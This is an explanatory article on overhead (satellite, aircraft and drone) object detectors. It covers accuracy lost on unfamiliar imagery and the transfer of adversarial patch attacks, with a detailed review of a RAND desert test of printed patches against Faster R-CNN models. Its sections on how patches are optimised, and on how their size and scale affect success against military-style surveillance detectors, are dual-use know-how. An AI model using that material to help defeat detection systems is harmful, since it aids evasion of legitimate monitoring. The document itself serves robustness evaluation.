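# Overhead object detectors on unfamiliar imagery: lost accuracy and the transfer of adversarial attacks

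## What overhead detectors, distribution shift and adversarial patches are

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class name and a score. An overhead detector does this for images taken looking down at the ground from a satellite, an aircraft or a drone. *Object Detection in Aerial Images* (Ding, Xue and colleagues, 2021) lists uses such as urban management, precision agriculture and disaster relief. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks, so what they can recognise depends on the labelled images they were trained on. A detector that does well on one collection of satellite images may do much worse on images of another country or from another camera. An attacker may also place a pattern in the scene that was computed to make the detector err. The two problems interact, because the attacker also prepares the pattern on one set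 of images and then uses it on others.

Objects in overhead images are small and numerous, and they appear at every angle. In the second version of DOTA, Ding and colleagues' dataset, an image has 159 labelled objects on average, compared with 7 in COCO, a standard collection of ground-level photographs. About 77% of the DOTA objects are between 10 and 50 pixels high. An object's length in pixels depends on the ground sample distance (GSD), the width of ground that one pixel covers. At a GSD of 0.3 m, a 3 m object is ten pixels long. The images can be 20,000 pixels wide, which is too large for a graphics processor's memory, so Ding and colleagues cut them into overlapping tiles of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, ran the detector on each tile and then merged the boxes.

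### How a detector turns an image into boxes

Two designs from 2015 show the main ways to detect objects. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) splits the work into two stages. In the first, a stack of convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position, turns the picture into a coarse grid of features. A small network then slides over this grid and scores nine reference boxes, or anchors (three sizes in three shapes), at each position. This objectness score rates whether the box contains an object of any class. The network also corrects each anchor's position and size. A grid of about 2,400 positions gives about 21,600 anchors per image. The second stage takes the best of the corrected boxes, called proposals (300 per image in the headline results), and assigns each a class or rejects it as background.

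Ren and colleagues trained their detector by counting an anchor as an object if it closely overlapped a labelled box, and as background if it had little or no overlap with any labelled box. An object that the annotators left out therefore becomes a training example of background, which matters when two datasets follow different labelling rules.

Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, dropped the proposal stage. Their detector, YOLO, divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid, and each cell predicts two boxes and one set of class probabilities, so a single pass yields 98 candidate boxes. Each box has a confidence value, which is the probability that it contains an object multiplied by how well the box is expected to fit. YOLO multiplies this confidence by the class probability to get the final score. A box with near-zero confidence therefore disappears, however high its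 class probability, and an attacker can target either factor. Redmon and Farhadi (2018), in *YOLOv3*, gave every box its own objectness score and made predictions at three scales, which helped with small objects.

Surveys still sort detectors by this division, although newer versions have changed many details. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) presents Faster R-CNN as a two-stage design built for accuracy, and *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) describes single-stage models as faster and generally slightly less accurate. It is doubtful that single-stage models are less accurate on overhead images. When Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023) ranked common detectors on DOTA in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, two YOLO versions came first and second, ahead of every two-stage model.

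Both designs are closed-set detectors, which means they can only output classes from their training set. Such a detector either misses an unfamiliar kind of vehicle or mislabels it as one of those classes. An open-vocabulary detector instead searches for whatever class the user names in text.

### Intersection over union and mean average precision

Evaluators judge a detector's box by comparing it with the box an annotator drew. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and 0.5 is a common pass mark. Suppose a car fills a box 20 pixels square, and the detector's box is the same size but 5 pixels too far to the right. The shared area is 15 × 20 = 300 pixels, the total area is 400 + 400 − 300 = 500, and the IoU is 0.6. If the box were 7 pixels off, the IoU would fall to 0.48, below the pass mark. The same 7-pixel error on an object 200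 pixels square would leave an IoU of 0.93, so small objects need much more precise boxes to pass.

Now suppose the image holds four cars and the detector returns four boxes labelled "car". In order of score, the first two boxes are right, the third is on a shadow and the fourth is right, so one car has no box. Precision is the share of returned boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real cars found. As each box is counted in turn, recall goes 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75, and precision goes 1, 1, 0.67, 0.75. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, here 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. Some benchmarks smooth the curve first, which changes the figure slightly. If the average precision for ships is 0.31, the mean average precision (mAP) over the two classes is 0.50.

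mAP is a mean over classes, so a class with ten examples counts as much as one with ten thousand, and a middling mAP can hide large differences between classes. *LUAI Challenge 2021 on Learning to Understand Aerial Images* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2021) reports a contest on DOTA whose winning entry reached an mAP of 0.59. That entry scored 0.88 for airports and 0.14 for helicopters.

The IoU threshold also makes a large difference to mAP. On COCO, YOLOv3 scored 0.579 at a threshold of 0.5 and averaged 0.330 over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Two mAP figures are therefore comparable only if the evaluators used the same threshold and the same classes. Redmon and Farhadi also objected that mAP depends only on the rank order of boxes within each class. False boxes that score below the last correct one do not lower mAP, but a user who has to pick one cut-off score for the whole system may well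 see them.

### The main datasets

A few public datasets recur in research on overhead detection. *xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) contains about a million labelled objects in satellite images. *Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images* (Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced DIOR, whose 23,463 images span a very wide range of resolutions, according to *Generalization-Enhanced Few-Shot Object Detection in Remote Sensing* (2025). *FAIR1M* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is meant for fine distinctions, such as telling one model of airliner from another. COWC (Cars Overhead with Context), from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, covers only cars.

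| Dataset | Source of the images | GSD | Classes | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xView | WorldView-3 satellite | 0.3 m | 60 | Mines, ports, airfields, towns, countryside and coasts on several continents |
| DOTA-v2.0 | Google Earth, Gaofen-2 and Jilin-1 satellites, CycloMedia aircraft | 0.1–4.5 m | 18 | Airports, harbours and similar sites worldwide; Rotterdam from the air |
| DIOR | Google Earth | 0.5–30 m | 20 | Varied sites, with classes such as overpass and chimney |
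| FAIR1M | Gaofen satellites, Google Earth | 0.3–0.8 m | 37, in 5 groups | Many countries in Asia, America, Europe and elsewhere |
| COWC | Aircraft | High resolution | 1 | Six locations, at similar times of day |
| COCO | Ground-level photographs | Does not apply | 80 | General-purpose |

The datasets' metadata is less complete than the table suggests. Ding and colleagues know the GSD of only 30% of the images in DOTA-v2.0, so anyone matching another dataset to it by resolution has to estimate the rest. DOTA, unlike FAIR1M, also doesn't record latitude and longitude, which makes it hard to check whether it shows the same places as another collection.

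High scores are also rare on some of these sets even without a change of domain. The best of three baseline detectors that Lam and colleagues trained on xView reached an mAP of 0.26 on held-out xView images. The pickup truck and hut/tent classes scored below 0.01 in every run, although each had over a thousand examples. A low score for pickup trucks in a new place would therefore be weak evidence that the change of place caused it.

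### Domains and the ways they differ

A domain is the combination of place, sensor, height, viewing angle, season and labelling rules under which a set of images was collected and labelled. One dataset can contain several domains, and Xia and colleagues describe the differences between DOTA-v2.0's image sources as domain shifts. Distribution shift is any difference between the images and labels used to train a model and those found where it is used.

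Under covariate shift, the distribution of images, p(x), changes, but the distribution of labels for a given image, p(y | x), stays the same. A car 4.5 m long takes up 45 pixels in DOTA's aircraft images, which have a GSD of 0.1 m and are usually in colour. In the Gaofen-2 satellite images, which have a GSD of 0.81 m and are in grey, the same car is less than six pixels long. The correct label is "car" in both, but the satellite image has far less detail for the detector to use. Some of the aircraft images were also taken at a slant of about 45 degrees, so they show the sides of vehicles.

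Label shift is a change in p(y), the frequency of the classes. Buildings and small cars dominate xView because they are common in densely populated areas, so a team that uses an xView detector at a remote mine will encounter a different mix of classes. The share of empty ground can also change. In DOTA-v2.0, objects cover 3.7% of the area of the Google Earth images, which the makers selected around objects of interest, but only 0.3% of the area of the Gaofen-2 and Jilin-1 images. If a detector finds the same fraction of objects and produces false alarms at the same rate per square kilometre of background, its precision will still be lower on the emptier images.

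A change in labelling rules can lower a detector's score even when the images stay the same. For version 1.5 of DOTA, Ding and colleagues kept the 2,806 images of version 1.0 and added labels for objects smaller than ten pixels. The number of labelled small vehicles rose from 48,891 to 242,276. A detector that reproduced the old labels perfectly would find only about 20% of the small vehicles in the new ones, and an evaluator unaware of the change would blame the detector. Datasets also differ in how they mark an object's position. *RingMoE* (2025) describes DIOR-R, which has the same images as DIOR but uses boxes rotated to align with the objects. COWC marks each car with a single point at its centre, so Lam and colleagues had to draw boxes of 20 by 20 pixels around the points for a comparison with xView.

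In practice, the changes occur together. Going from xView to COWC changes the camera, the places, the mix of classes and the form of the labels, and an evaluator cannot determine from a single mAP figure which of these lowered accuracy.

### Adversarial examples and patches

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model err. In the standard definition, given by Mei and colleagues, a classifier f correctly labels an image x as y, and the attacker looks for an image x\* close to x for which f(x\*) ≠ y. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses which wrong label f should give. "Close" usually means that the change stays under a limit set low enough that a person wouldn't notice it.

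Changes this faint, spread over the whole picture, are mostly a digital threat because the attacker has to edit the image file after the camera has taken the picture. Mei and colleagues note that such changes lose their effect in the physical world, since cameras do not pick them up. Attackers usually get around this with an adversarial patch, a confined region of the image whose pixels they optimise to make the detector err. The change within that region can be as visible as the attacker likes. The aim may be to make the detector miss an object, assign it the wrong class, or draw a box where there is no object. A patch can lie on the object or beside it.

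Covering part of a truck with anything at all may hide it from a detector. Careful experimenters therefore repeat the test with a random or plain control patch of the same size, and attribute only the difference between the two results to the attack.

An attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its internal parameters, and can calculate directly how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge. They can either query the target many times and estimate the effect of each change from its outputs, or optimise the patch against a surrogate model, a stand-in they control, and hope that the patch also works on the target. White-box results show how much harm an attack could do, but not how likely an outsider is to achieve it.

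A detector's accuracy on clean (unattacked) images is a poor guide to its performance on unfamiliar imagery or under attack. In tests by Mei and colleagues, YOLOv5 ranked first on clean DOTA images but fell out of the top five when they placed patches beside the targets. Faster R-CNN, which was not in the top five on clean images, ranked first with the patches in place. These were white-box attacks on one dataset, so the order could well differ with other attacks or datasets.

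### Four kinds of transfer

An attack transfers when it succeeds on something the attacker did not optimise it on. Researchers use the word for at least four kinds of transfer, so a claim that a patch "transfers well" is hard to assess without knowing which kind they tested.

The mildest form of transfer is to new images, where the model stays the same but the patch appears in images that were not used to make it. Those images may come from the same dataset or from another domain. Success on new images from the same dataset is weak evidence that the patch will work in another domain.

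Transfer to another architecture keeps the training data and changes the network design, for instance from a Faster R-CNN trained on DOTA to a YOLO trained on DOTA. Transfer to a model with other training data keeps the design and changes the images it learned from, for instance from a YOLO trained on DOTA to a YOLO trained on xView. An outsider may be able to guess a detector's design without knowing which images its owners trained it on.

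To transfer a patch from pixels to a physical object, someone prints it, lays it outdoors and photographs it. Ink, sunlight, viewing angle and distance all alter the pattern before it reaches the model. Resolution also sets a hard limit on the pattern's detail, because anything finer than a pixel blurs into its surroundings. A patch 3 m wide covers 10 by 10 pixels at a GSD of 0.3 m and 30 by 30 at 0.1 m.

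Many experiments change several of these at once. If a patch made on a DOTA-trained Faster R-CNN fails against an xView-trained YOLO, the cause could be either the detector's design or its training data, and finding out takes two more tests that each change only one of them. The desert experiment in the next section, which uses satellite-trained detectors and printed patches, has this problem. A change of domain also complicates the results, because a patch can't hide a vehicle that the detector already misses. The conditional attack success rate, explained in a later section, accounts for this by counting only images that the model still gets right with a control patch.

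A change of domain raises two separate questions. The first is how it affects a detector's clean accuracy. The second is whether attacks weaken, keep working, or start to cause a different kind of error.

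## A worked case: satellite-trained detectors and printed patches in the desert

In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried to use printed patches to fool four detectors on drone video of a Jeep in the California desert. Most of the team worked at the RAND Corporation, and one member worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The setting was new for both the detectors and the patches, so the study illustrates most of the difficulties discussed in later sections. Its results are for Faster R-CNN, a 2015 design, and newer detectors may well behave differently.

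Hartnett and colleagues wanted to know whether patches still work in the physical world. They considered the physical attack the realistic threat, arguing that an attacker who can edit image files inside a defender's network could do far more damage in other ways. They add that a patch matters only if it works at least as well as cheap alternatives such as camouflage.

### The detectors and the filming

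All four detectors began as the same Faster R-CNN, already trained on COCO's ground-level photographs. Hartnett and colleagues left one unchanged and fine-tuned the other three, continuing their training on smaller, more relevant datasets. One was fine-tuned on xView's satellite images. Another was fine-tuned on COWC's aircraft images, which have a GSD of 0.15 m and labels that here sorted vehicles into four groups (sedan, pickup, other and unknown). The dataset for the last, OATML, was left over from an earlier RAND project and has a single class, a rented Humvee filmed from a low-flying drone in the California desert. The same operator flew the same equipment for the new test, so OATML is by far the closest match to it.

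Training each detector took only one to eight hours of GPU time. After each pass through the training data, the team measured mAP on the test images, and they kept the version that scored best. This slightly inflates the clean scores, because the test images helped to choose the model.

The site was a property in Kern County with cabins, a garage, Joshua trees and brush. A drone followed the Jeep Wrangler around the property and recorded 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 ft (122 m) and all but one at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. The sun glared off the bodywork, the wheels threw up dust, and trees sometimes hid part of the vehicle. Hartnett and colleagues knew that none of their training sets matched these conditions well. They regarded the mismatch as a merit because many real users will also run a lightly fine-tuned model on images unlike its training images.

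### How the patches were made

The team used a method that Lee and Kolter published in 2019. It fixes a square region of the image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels inside it to raise the detector's loss, the error measure that training normally lowers. The reference answers are the detector's own outputs on the clean image, so the attacker needs no labels. For Faster R-CNN the loss has four parts:

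loss = class error + box error + objectness error + proposal-box error

As the optimisation ran, class error grew the most. Objectness error also grew, reaching about a third of the class error for most detectors. For the OATML detector the two errors were comparable, probably because it has only one class. Proposal-box error hardly changed, and final box error fell. The patches therefore mainly affected how the detectors classified objects and whether they detected them as objects, and had much less effect on where they drew the boxes.

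Each detector got two patches, one 160 pixels square and one 320. Lee and Kolter's method can also rotate, resize, shift and brighten the patch at random during optimisation, so that its effect doesn't depend on one exact view. Hartnett and colleagues used none of these random changes for seven of the eight patches. They only resized the small xView patch, at random, to between half and double its size.

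### Scores with the patches pasted in digitally

The team first pasted the patches into each detector's own test images. The random patch in the table below is the noise from which the optimisation started, and it serves as the control. Each cell gives mAP first, then mean average recall (mAR), which measures how many of the labelled objects the detector found. Both are averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

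| Detector | No patch | Random, 160 px | Trained, 160 px | Random, 320 px | Trained, 320 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OATML | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.14 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.73 |
| COWC | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.19 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| xView | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.04 / 0.11 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.03 |
| COCO only | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

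With the small trained patch, the COWC detector's mAP fell from 0.45 to 0.19. The random patch lowered it to 0.40, so covering part of the picture accounted for 0.05 of the drop and the optimised pattern for the other 0.21. For the large patch, covering accounted for 0.18 and the pattern for 0.27. The loss from covering depends on how much of the picture the patch hides. A 320-pixel patch takes up 39% of a 512-pixel tile cut from the xView images, but only 5% of an OATML video frame, where the random patch made no difference to mAP.

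The OATML row is unusual because the small trained patch cut mAP from 0.71 to 0.14 but barely changed mAR, which was 0.76 with the random patch and 0.74 with the trained one. The detector still found almost as many Humvees, so nearly all of the lost mAP must come from false boxes that scored higher than the correct ones. With five higher-scoring false boxes for each correct one, precision is about 0.17 even if the detector finds every Humvee. This patch would have done very little to hide a Humvee, but it would have given an analyst many false alarms to clear.

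The large patch cut the COWC detector's mAR from 0.38 to 0.01. It appears to suppress correct detections, though some of the drop could come from crowding. The scoring counts at most 100 boxes per image, so a patch that generates enough high-scoring false boxes can push correct ones off the list.

The COCO-only detector scored zero on COWC's clean overhead images of cars, even though the team translated the labels so that a sedan counted as COCO's "car" and a pickup as its "truck". Its row contains no information about the attack, because a score of zero can't fall. Hartnett and colleagues write that the large trained patch did the most damage to each fine-tuned detector, but in their table the xView detector did worse with the small one (0.00 against 0.02). The xView detector's clean score was only 0.05, so little can be concluded from either number.

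### One patch on three kinds of image

Hartnett and colleagues then kept the xView detector and its small patch, and changed only the images, to test transfer to other domains.

On xView images, the patch caused the detector to draw many false boxes inside the patch and stop reporting real objects elsewhere in the image. On COWC images, the false boxes remained, but the detector still found real objects outside the patch. On OATML images, the detector again drew many false boxes, some extending well beyond the patch, and it missed the Humvee in some images but not in others. The patch therefore added false detections on all three datasets but hid real objects less reliably on COWC and OATML than on xView, a difference that a single measure of whether the patch "still worked" would have missed.

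This comparison rests on example pictures. The team did not report the xView detector's mAP on the other two datasets or show the same images with random patches, so the size of the change is unknown. The cause is also unknown, because xView and COWC images differ in scale, camera, sharpness and surroundings. A 4.5 m car is 15 pixels long in an xView image and 30 in a COWC image.

### What the xView detector reported in the desert

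In one desert frame, the xView detector labelled the Jeep a haul truck, a large dump truck used in mines. It labelled it a truck in another frame and a building in a close-up. It also drew boxes in the background, some around no identifiable object. Hartnett and colleagues found many of the predicted classes reasonable for a model that had never seen such scenery. They attributed the "building" label to the close range. An object 200 pixels long would measure 60 m in an xView image.

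A better label was available, since the xView class list of Lam and colleagues includes "small car" under passenger vehicles and puts "haul truck" under engineering vehicles. Their best baseline reached an average precision of 0.41 for small cars on xView images, so the class is learnable.

In all three of these frames the Jeep had a printed patch on its roof. The patch had no visible effect, so it is reasonable to treat the labels as the detector's ordinary behaviour, though they aren't strictly clean examples. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, December 2022), a second account of the desert test, reports that the xView detector often labelled the Jeep a building. It also reports that without patches all three fine-tuned detectors put a box around the Jeep in most frames, whatever label they gave it. The COWC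 and OATML detectors identified it as a vehicle. In the unfamiliar setting, then, the xView detector seems to have kept much of its ability to locate the Jeep but lost the ability to classify it.

### The printed patches

For the main physical test, the team printed two patches on sheets of matte paper 4 ft (1.2 m) square. They also tried office paper, larger sheets and fabric. They fixed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route, then ran all four detectors on every image with a patch in it. An attack was white-box if the patch was tested on the detector it was made for, and black-box otherwise.

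Hartnett and colleagues put the patches on a moving Jeep to test them against many different backgrounds. They acknowledge that this placement makes little sense for hiding a vehicle, since the expected false boxes would sit on top of it and give it away. They expected the patches to work at low altitude and fail once the drone climbed past some height, but they found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. The detectors drew no false boxes on the patches and kept detecting the Jeep. This was true for every detector, patch size, print size and type of paper they tried.

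The team ran several checks in case a simple mistake had caused the failure. They photographed two of the prints close up with a phone, and the xView detector drew many false boxes on both but none on a photograph of a white wall, so the patterns had evidently survived printing. A print of random noise in similar colours would have been a better control than a white wall, because it would have shown whether the detector was responding to the optimised pattern or to any busy texture. When the team photographed the Jeep by phone with several patches attached, the detector drew no false boxes, which pointed to distance or lighting as the problem.

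Hartnett and colleagues also pasted a patch digitally into a desert frame, and it worked, so desert scenery alone does not protect a detector. They took this as support for the view that the difficulty lay in moving the patch to the physical world. But a pasted patch keeps every pixel and its original size, while a photographed one is smaller, blurred and differently lit. Pasting in a patch shrunk to the size of the print in the video would have separated the effect of size from the effects of ink and light.

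The last check came closest to this. On an xView test image, the team reduced the patch to 89.5% of its size (143 pixels for a 160-pixel patch), and the attack stopped working entirely. It also stopped when they left the patch alone and shrank the image around it by the same factor. They tried several resizing methods and showed the one that weakened the attack least. Resizing smooths fine detail, which might explain the first result, but in the second the patch's pixels didn't change.

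This sensitivity to scale is hard to reconcile with the earlier comparison, in which the same detector kept drawing false boxes when the patch moved from xView to COWC images, where cars are twice as long in pixels. If a 10% change in the scale of the scene defeats a patch, a 100% change should have defeated it too. One illustrated example isn't enough to resolve the conflict, and the resizing result would need to be repeated on many images before anyone relied on the 89.5% figure.

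### Patch size in metres and in pixels

Hartnett and colleagues suspect that scale was the main reason for the failure. The patch in the digital attack was 160 pixels wide, and an xView pixel covers 0.3 m of ground, so the patch corresponded to a width of 48 m, or more than ten car lengths. The print on the Jeep in the physical attack was 1.2 m wide, about one-fortieth of that.

The camera also matters, because a detector receives only pixels. The study gives the drone's altitude but not the GSD of the video. If a frame taken from 400 ft showed 150 m of ground across its 1,920 pixels, the GSD would be about 0.08 m. The 1.2 m print would then span about 16 pixels, a tenth of the width at which the team optimised the small patch. From 100 ft with the same lens, it would span about 62. The team prepared only one patch for changes of size, and only down to half size, or 80 pixels. On these assumptions,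 every flight above about 80 ft would have put even that patch outside its intended range.

That fits what Zhang and colleagues saw. In their account, the patches failed less completely than in the June version. At about 100 ft, the patches made the OATML and xView detectors split the Jeep into two boxes, whereas without patches both had drawn one box around the whole Jeep from a similar height. Above roughly 100 ft, the effect vanished because the camera could no longer resolve the patterns.

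Whether a Jeep split between two boxes counts as a successful attack depends on the scoring. If each box covers half of the vehicle, neither has an IoU above 0.5, and a strict evaluation would record a miss and two false alarms. A person watching the screen would still see that the detector had found something. The two accounts can both be true if "worked as intended" in the first meant false boxes on the patch and a missing Jeep, but someone who read only the June study would not learn of the partial effect.

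### How far the results support the conclusions

The xView detector performed poorly even on its own test images, with an mAP of 0.05. The baseline supplied by the organisers of the xView contest scored about 0.22. *Reduced Focal Loss* (Sergievskiy and Ponamarev, 2019), which describes the winning entry, reports 0.24 for a plain Faster R-CNN and 0.28 for the best single model, after an initial 24 hours of training on two graphics cards. The design and the data therefore allow much better results than 0.05.

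The gap is smaller than it looks because the scores follow different rules. *xView Baselines and Scoring*, from DIUx, the US defence unit that ran the contest, specifies the PASCAL VOC method. In its standard form, this method counts a box as correct above an IoU of 0.5, according to the Open Images challenge documentation. Hartnett and colleagues used a stricter rule, averaging over thresholds up to 0.95. If that rule lowers the score here by the same proportion as it did for YOLOv3 on COCO, 0.22 becomes about 0.13. This conversion is rough, because scores for small objects probably fall further, but a good part of the gap is likely to remain.

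Scores this low aren't unusual on xView. *Generating Interpretable Poverty Maps using Object Detection in Satellite Images* (2020) describes a YOLOv3 that reached an mAP of only 0.07 on xView's 60 classes, and a second one, trained on ten broad parent classes, that reached 0.25. Much of the difficulty seems to be telling similar classes apart, even on familiar images. A detector that weak might call a Jeep a haul truck in a satellite image too. To attribute the error to the desert, one would need to know how often the same detector misnamed small cars on xView, and Hartnett and colleagues don't report this. Their frames show that a detector can give plausible wrong names in a new place, but not how much of this the new place caused.

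The failure of the printed patches is better supported, because they also failed against the OATML detector, which had a clean mAP of 0.71 and had learned from very similar footage. The digital results from the weak xView detector deserve more caution. Armory is a software package for testing models against attacks, and its *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation (Updated July 2021)* (2021) lists the same patch method against an xView detector with a clean mAP of 0.284. Patches of 50 to 100 pixels lowered that to between 0.193 and 0.173, a loss of about a third, whereas the weaker detector had dropped to zero. The Armory patches were smaller, which may account for some of the difference. The better detector was still vulnerable to another patch attack in the same evaluation, which lowered its mAP to 0.071.

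Hartnett and colleagues had 42 GB of desert video, some with patches and some without, but did not count the frames in which each detector found the Jeep under each condition. They published a handful of single frames and stated that the rest looked the same. They acknowledge that some of their evaluation was qualitative and that they did not search the possible settings systematically. They also list the missing random transformations as a limitation, since the technique is meant to help patches work in the real world. The desert trial therefore mostly tested a reduced form of the attack, which failed, and the one patch with random resizing did no better.

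They judge that patches pose no serious threat to overhead detectors with the models and methods of the time, though they do not claim that no physical attack could work. They also conjecture that even vastly greater resources would not produce a patch that works across a wide range of conditions. Zhang and colleagues go further and suggest that an attacker would need patches at least the size of football fields. The 48 m figure is about the width of an American football field, but it follows from the team's choice of 160 pixels. A 50-pixel patch in the Armory evaluation, which corresponds to 15 m at xView's resolution, still lowered mAP noticeably, at least digitally.

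Zhang and colleagues also calculate that a patch with a 99% success rate would fail once every 3.3 seconds in video at 30 frames per second, often enough for software to track the vehicle. The calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A patch that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next, so the gaps between detections could be much longer.

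*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) still cites the RAND work, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2022, for the view that academic attacks may fail in real-world situations. But in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022), Du, Chen and colleagues significantly reduced an overhead detector's performance by placing printed patches on and near cars. A later section describes their tests.

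## Comparing the two sets of images and measuring the accuracy lost

In the desert test, the camera, height, scenery and class list all changed at once, and the team did not measure clean accuracy on the footage. An evaluator facing new imagery can learn more by first listing how its images and labels differ from the training set, then measuring how much accuracy the detector loses on unattacked images because of those differences.

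Many of the differences change how a scene looks without changing what is in it. *Training Domain-invariant Object Detector Faster with Feature Replay and Slow Learner* (Lee, Seo and Jung, 2021) calls these nuisance factors. For drones, it lists height, viewing angle and time of day. For satellites, it lists the type of satellite, the GSD, and the positions of the satellite and the sun. If most training images share one value of a factor, such as daylight, the detector may come to depend on it. Differences in class frequency and labelling rules are not nuisance factors, because they concern the labels, but they can lower a score just as much.

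### Object size in pixels

The GSD determines how many pixels an object covers. The table below shows this for a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide. The last column gives the best possible IoU between the car and a reference box of 30 by 12 pixels, which fits the car exactly at a GSD of 0.15 m.

| GSD | Example | Car in pixels | Pixels on the car | Best IoU with the 30 × 12 box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
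| 0.30 m | xView | 15 × 6 | 90 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 m | COWC | 30 × 12 | 360 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 m | Sharpest DOTA images | 45 × 18 | 810 | 0.44 |

If a two-stage detector's reference boxes suit cars at 0.15 m per pixel, a car at 0.30 m per pixel fills only a quarter of its box. The first stage may then score the car as background or propose a box that is far too large. A reference box of another size may fit better, but most of the training examples at that size were other objects. In an xView image, 45 pixels is 13.5 m, the length of a lorry. Designers can change the box sizes by hand. In the DOTA contest described by Xia and colleagues, the third-placed team, from Hikvision, changed the scales and shapes of its reference boxes because settings developed on ground-level photographs did not suit aerial images.

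The learned features also depend on size. A filter three pixels wide covers 0.3 m of ground at a GSD of 0.10 m, but 0.9 m, half the width of the car, at 0.30 m. Deeper in the network, one cell of the feature grid often represents a width of 16 image pixels. The car spans nearly three cells at 0.10 m, but at 0.30 m it can fit inside one, along with some of the road around it. Before testing their xView detector in the desert, Hartnett and colleagues expected it to do badly at close range for reasons like these.

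Resizing the new images can give objects the expected number of pixels without restoring lost detail. An xView car enlarged three times is 45 pixels long but contains no more information than the 90 pixels it originally covered. Shrinking sharper images to match a coarser training set is usually safer, though it discards detail that a retrained detector could have used.

Published GSD figures aren't always reliable enough for this comparison. *Remote Sensing Object Detection Meets Deep Learning* (2023) gives DOTA's range as 0.1 to 1 m, while the table in the first section lists an upper limit of 4.5 m for version 2.0. A car is 4.5 pixels long at 1 m but only one pixel long at 4.5 m. Measuring objects of known length, such as cars or tennis courts, in both sets of images is a better check.

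### Viewing angle, sensor, place and season

From straight above, a car is a rectangle of roof, bonnet and boot. A slanted view also shows the doors and changes the outline, and tall buildings appear to lean across the street and hide what is behind them. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work which found that most satellite datasets contain only near-vertical views, and that models trained on these datasets do worse on slanted views.

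Two sensors can record different values for the same patch of ground because they differ in the wavelengths they pick up, their calibration and their noise. Haze adds to the difference by lowering contrast. The first layers of a network respond to small local differences in brightness and colour, so changes in these affect everything that later layers compute. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which performance fell even with a single satellite, because colours differed between the regions it photographed.

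A new place also has different road layouts, vehicles and ground. A detector learns to reject only the kinds of background in its training images, so boulders, sheds or shrubs absent from those images may look enough like vehicles to cause false alarms. A detector can also learn to rely on context, such as a parking bay around a car, and then miss cars on bare earth.

Season changes leaf cover, snow and the length of shadows. Comparing seasons requires each image's location as well as its date, since December is summer in New Zealand and winter in Utah. Sun and colleagues tested a FAIR1M-trained detector on images of the Gaoqi airport and the port of Dalian, each photographed in two different years. The detector still found objects under the changed light, but they show this only in example pictures, so the size of any loss in accuracy is unknown.

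### Class frequency and labelling rules

A detector's precision is lower on emptier images even if it works equally well on them, and the share of empty images can vary widely. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) uses aerial photographs cut into tiles 14 m square. Small vehicles appear in 6.3% of its DOTA training tiles, 1.3% of those from Selwyn in New Zealand and 0.7% of those from Utah.

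Suppose a detector finds every vehicle and produces one false box per thousand empty tiles. It would return 20,194 correct boxes and about 133 false ones on the DOTA validation tiles, a precision of 99%. It would return 1,900 correct boxes and about 269 false ones on the Utah test tiles, a precision of 88%. Class frequencies also affect training, because a network trained on far more cars than vans will tend to predict "car" when the image is ambiguous.

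Labelling rules need checking against the labels. Sun and colleagues set a minimum length of 16 pixels for labelled objects in FAIR1M because neural networks shrink the image as they process it. Their example is a 13 m ship, which is about 16 pixels long at a GSD of 0.8 m (they write that "longer" ships need no label, evidently a slip for shorter). This rule would exclude a 4.5 m car, which is only 15 pixels long even in the sharpest FAIR1M images. But "small car" is one of the dataset's classes, and detectors score well on it, so the annotators can't have applied the rule strictly.

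In an extreme case from outside overhead imagery, a detector lost almost all its accuracy on unfamiliar images. *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) tested detectors on two collections of leaf images, counting only the two diseases labeled in both. A detector trained on one collection scored an mAP of 0.755 on its own test images and 0.002 on the other collection. A detector trained on that other collection scored 0.371 there. The study proposes differing annotation conventions as a cause, since a detector learns the typical size and outline of the boxes in its training data. The leaves and photographs also differed, so the annotations may not account for all of the loss.

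### The Ben-David bound

A theorem by Ben-David and colleagues connects differences between domains to the error a model will make. In the form given by *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023), with λ for the last term, it is:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here h is the trained model. The source error, ε_S(h), is the share of examples it gets wrong in the domain it was trained on, and the target error, ε_T(h), is the share it gets wrong in the new domain.

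The divergence, d(S, T), measures how differently models can behave in the two domains. Any two models that the chosen design could produce disagree at some rate on source images and at some rate on target images. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates over all such pairs, so it depends on the model design as well as on the images.

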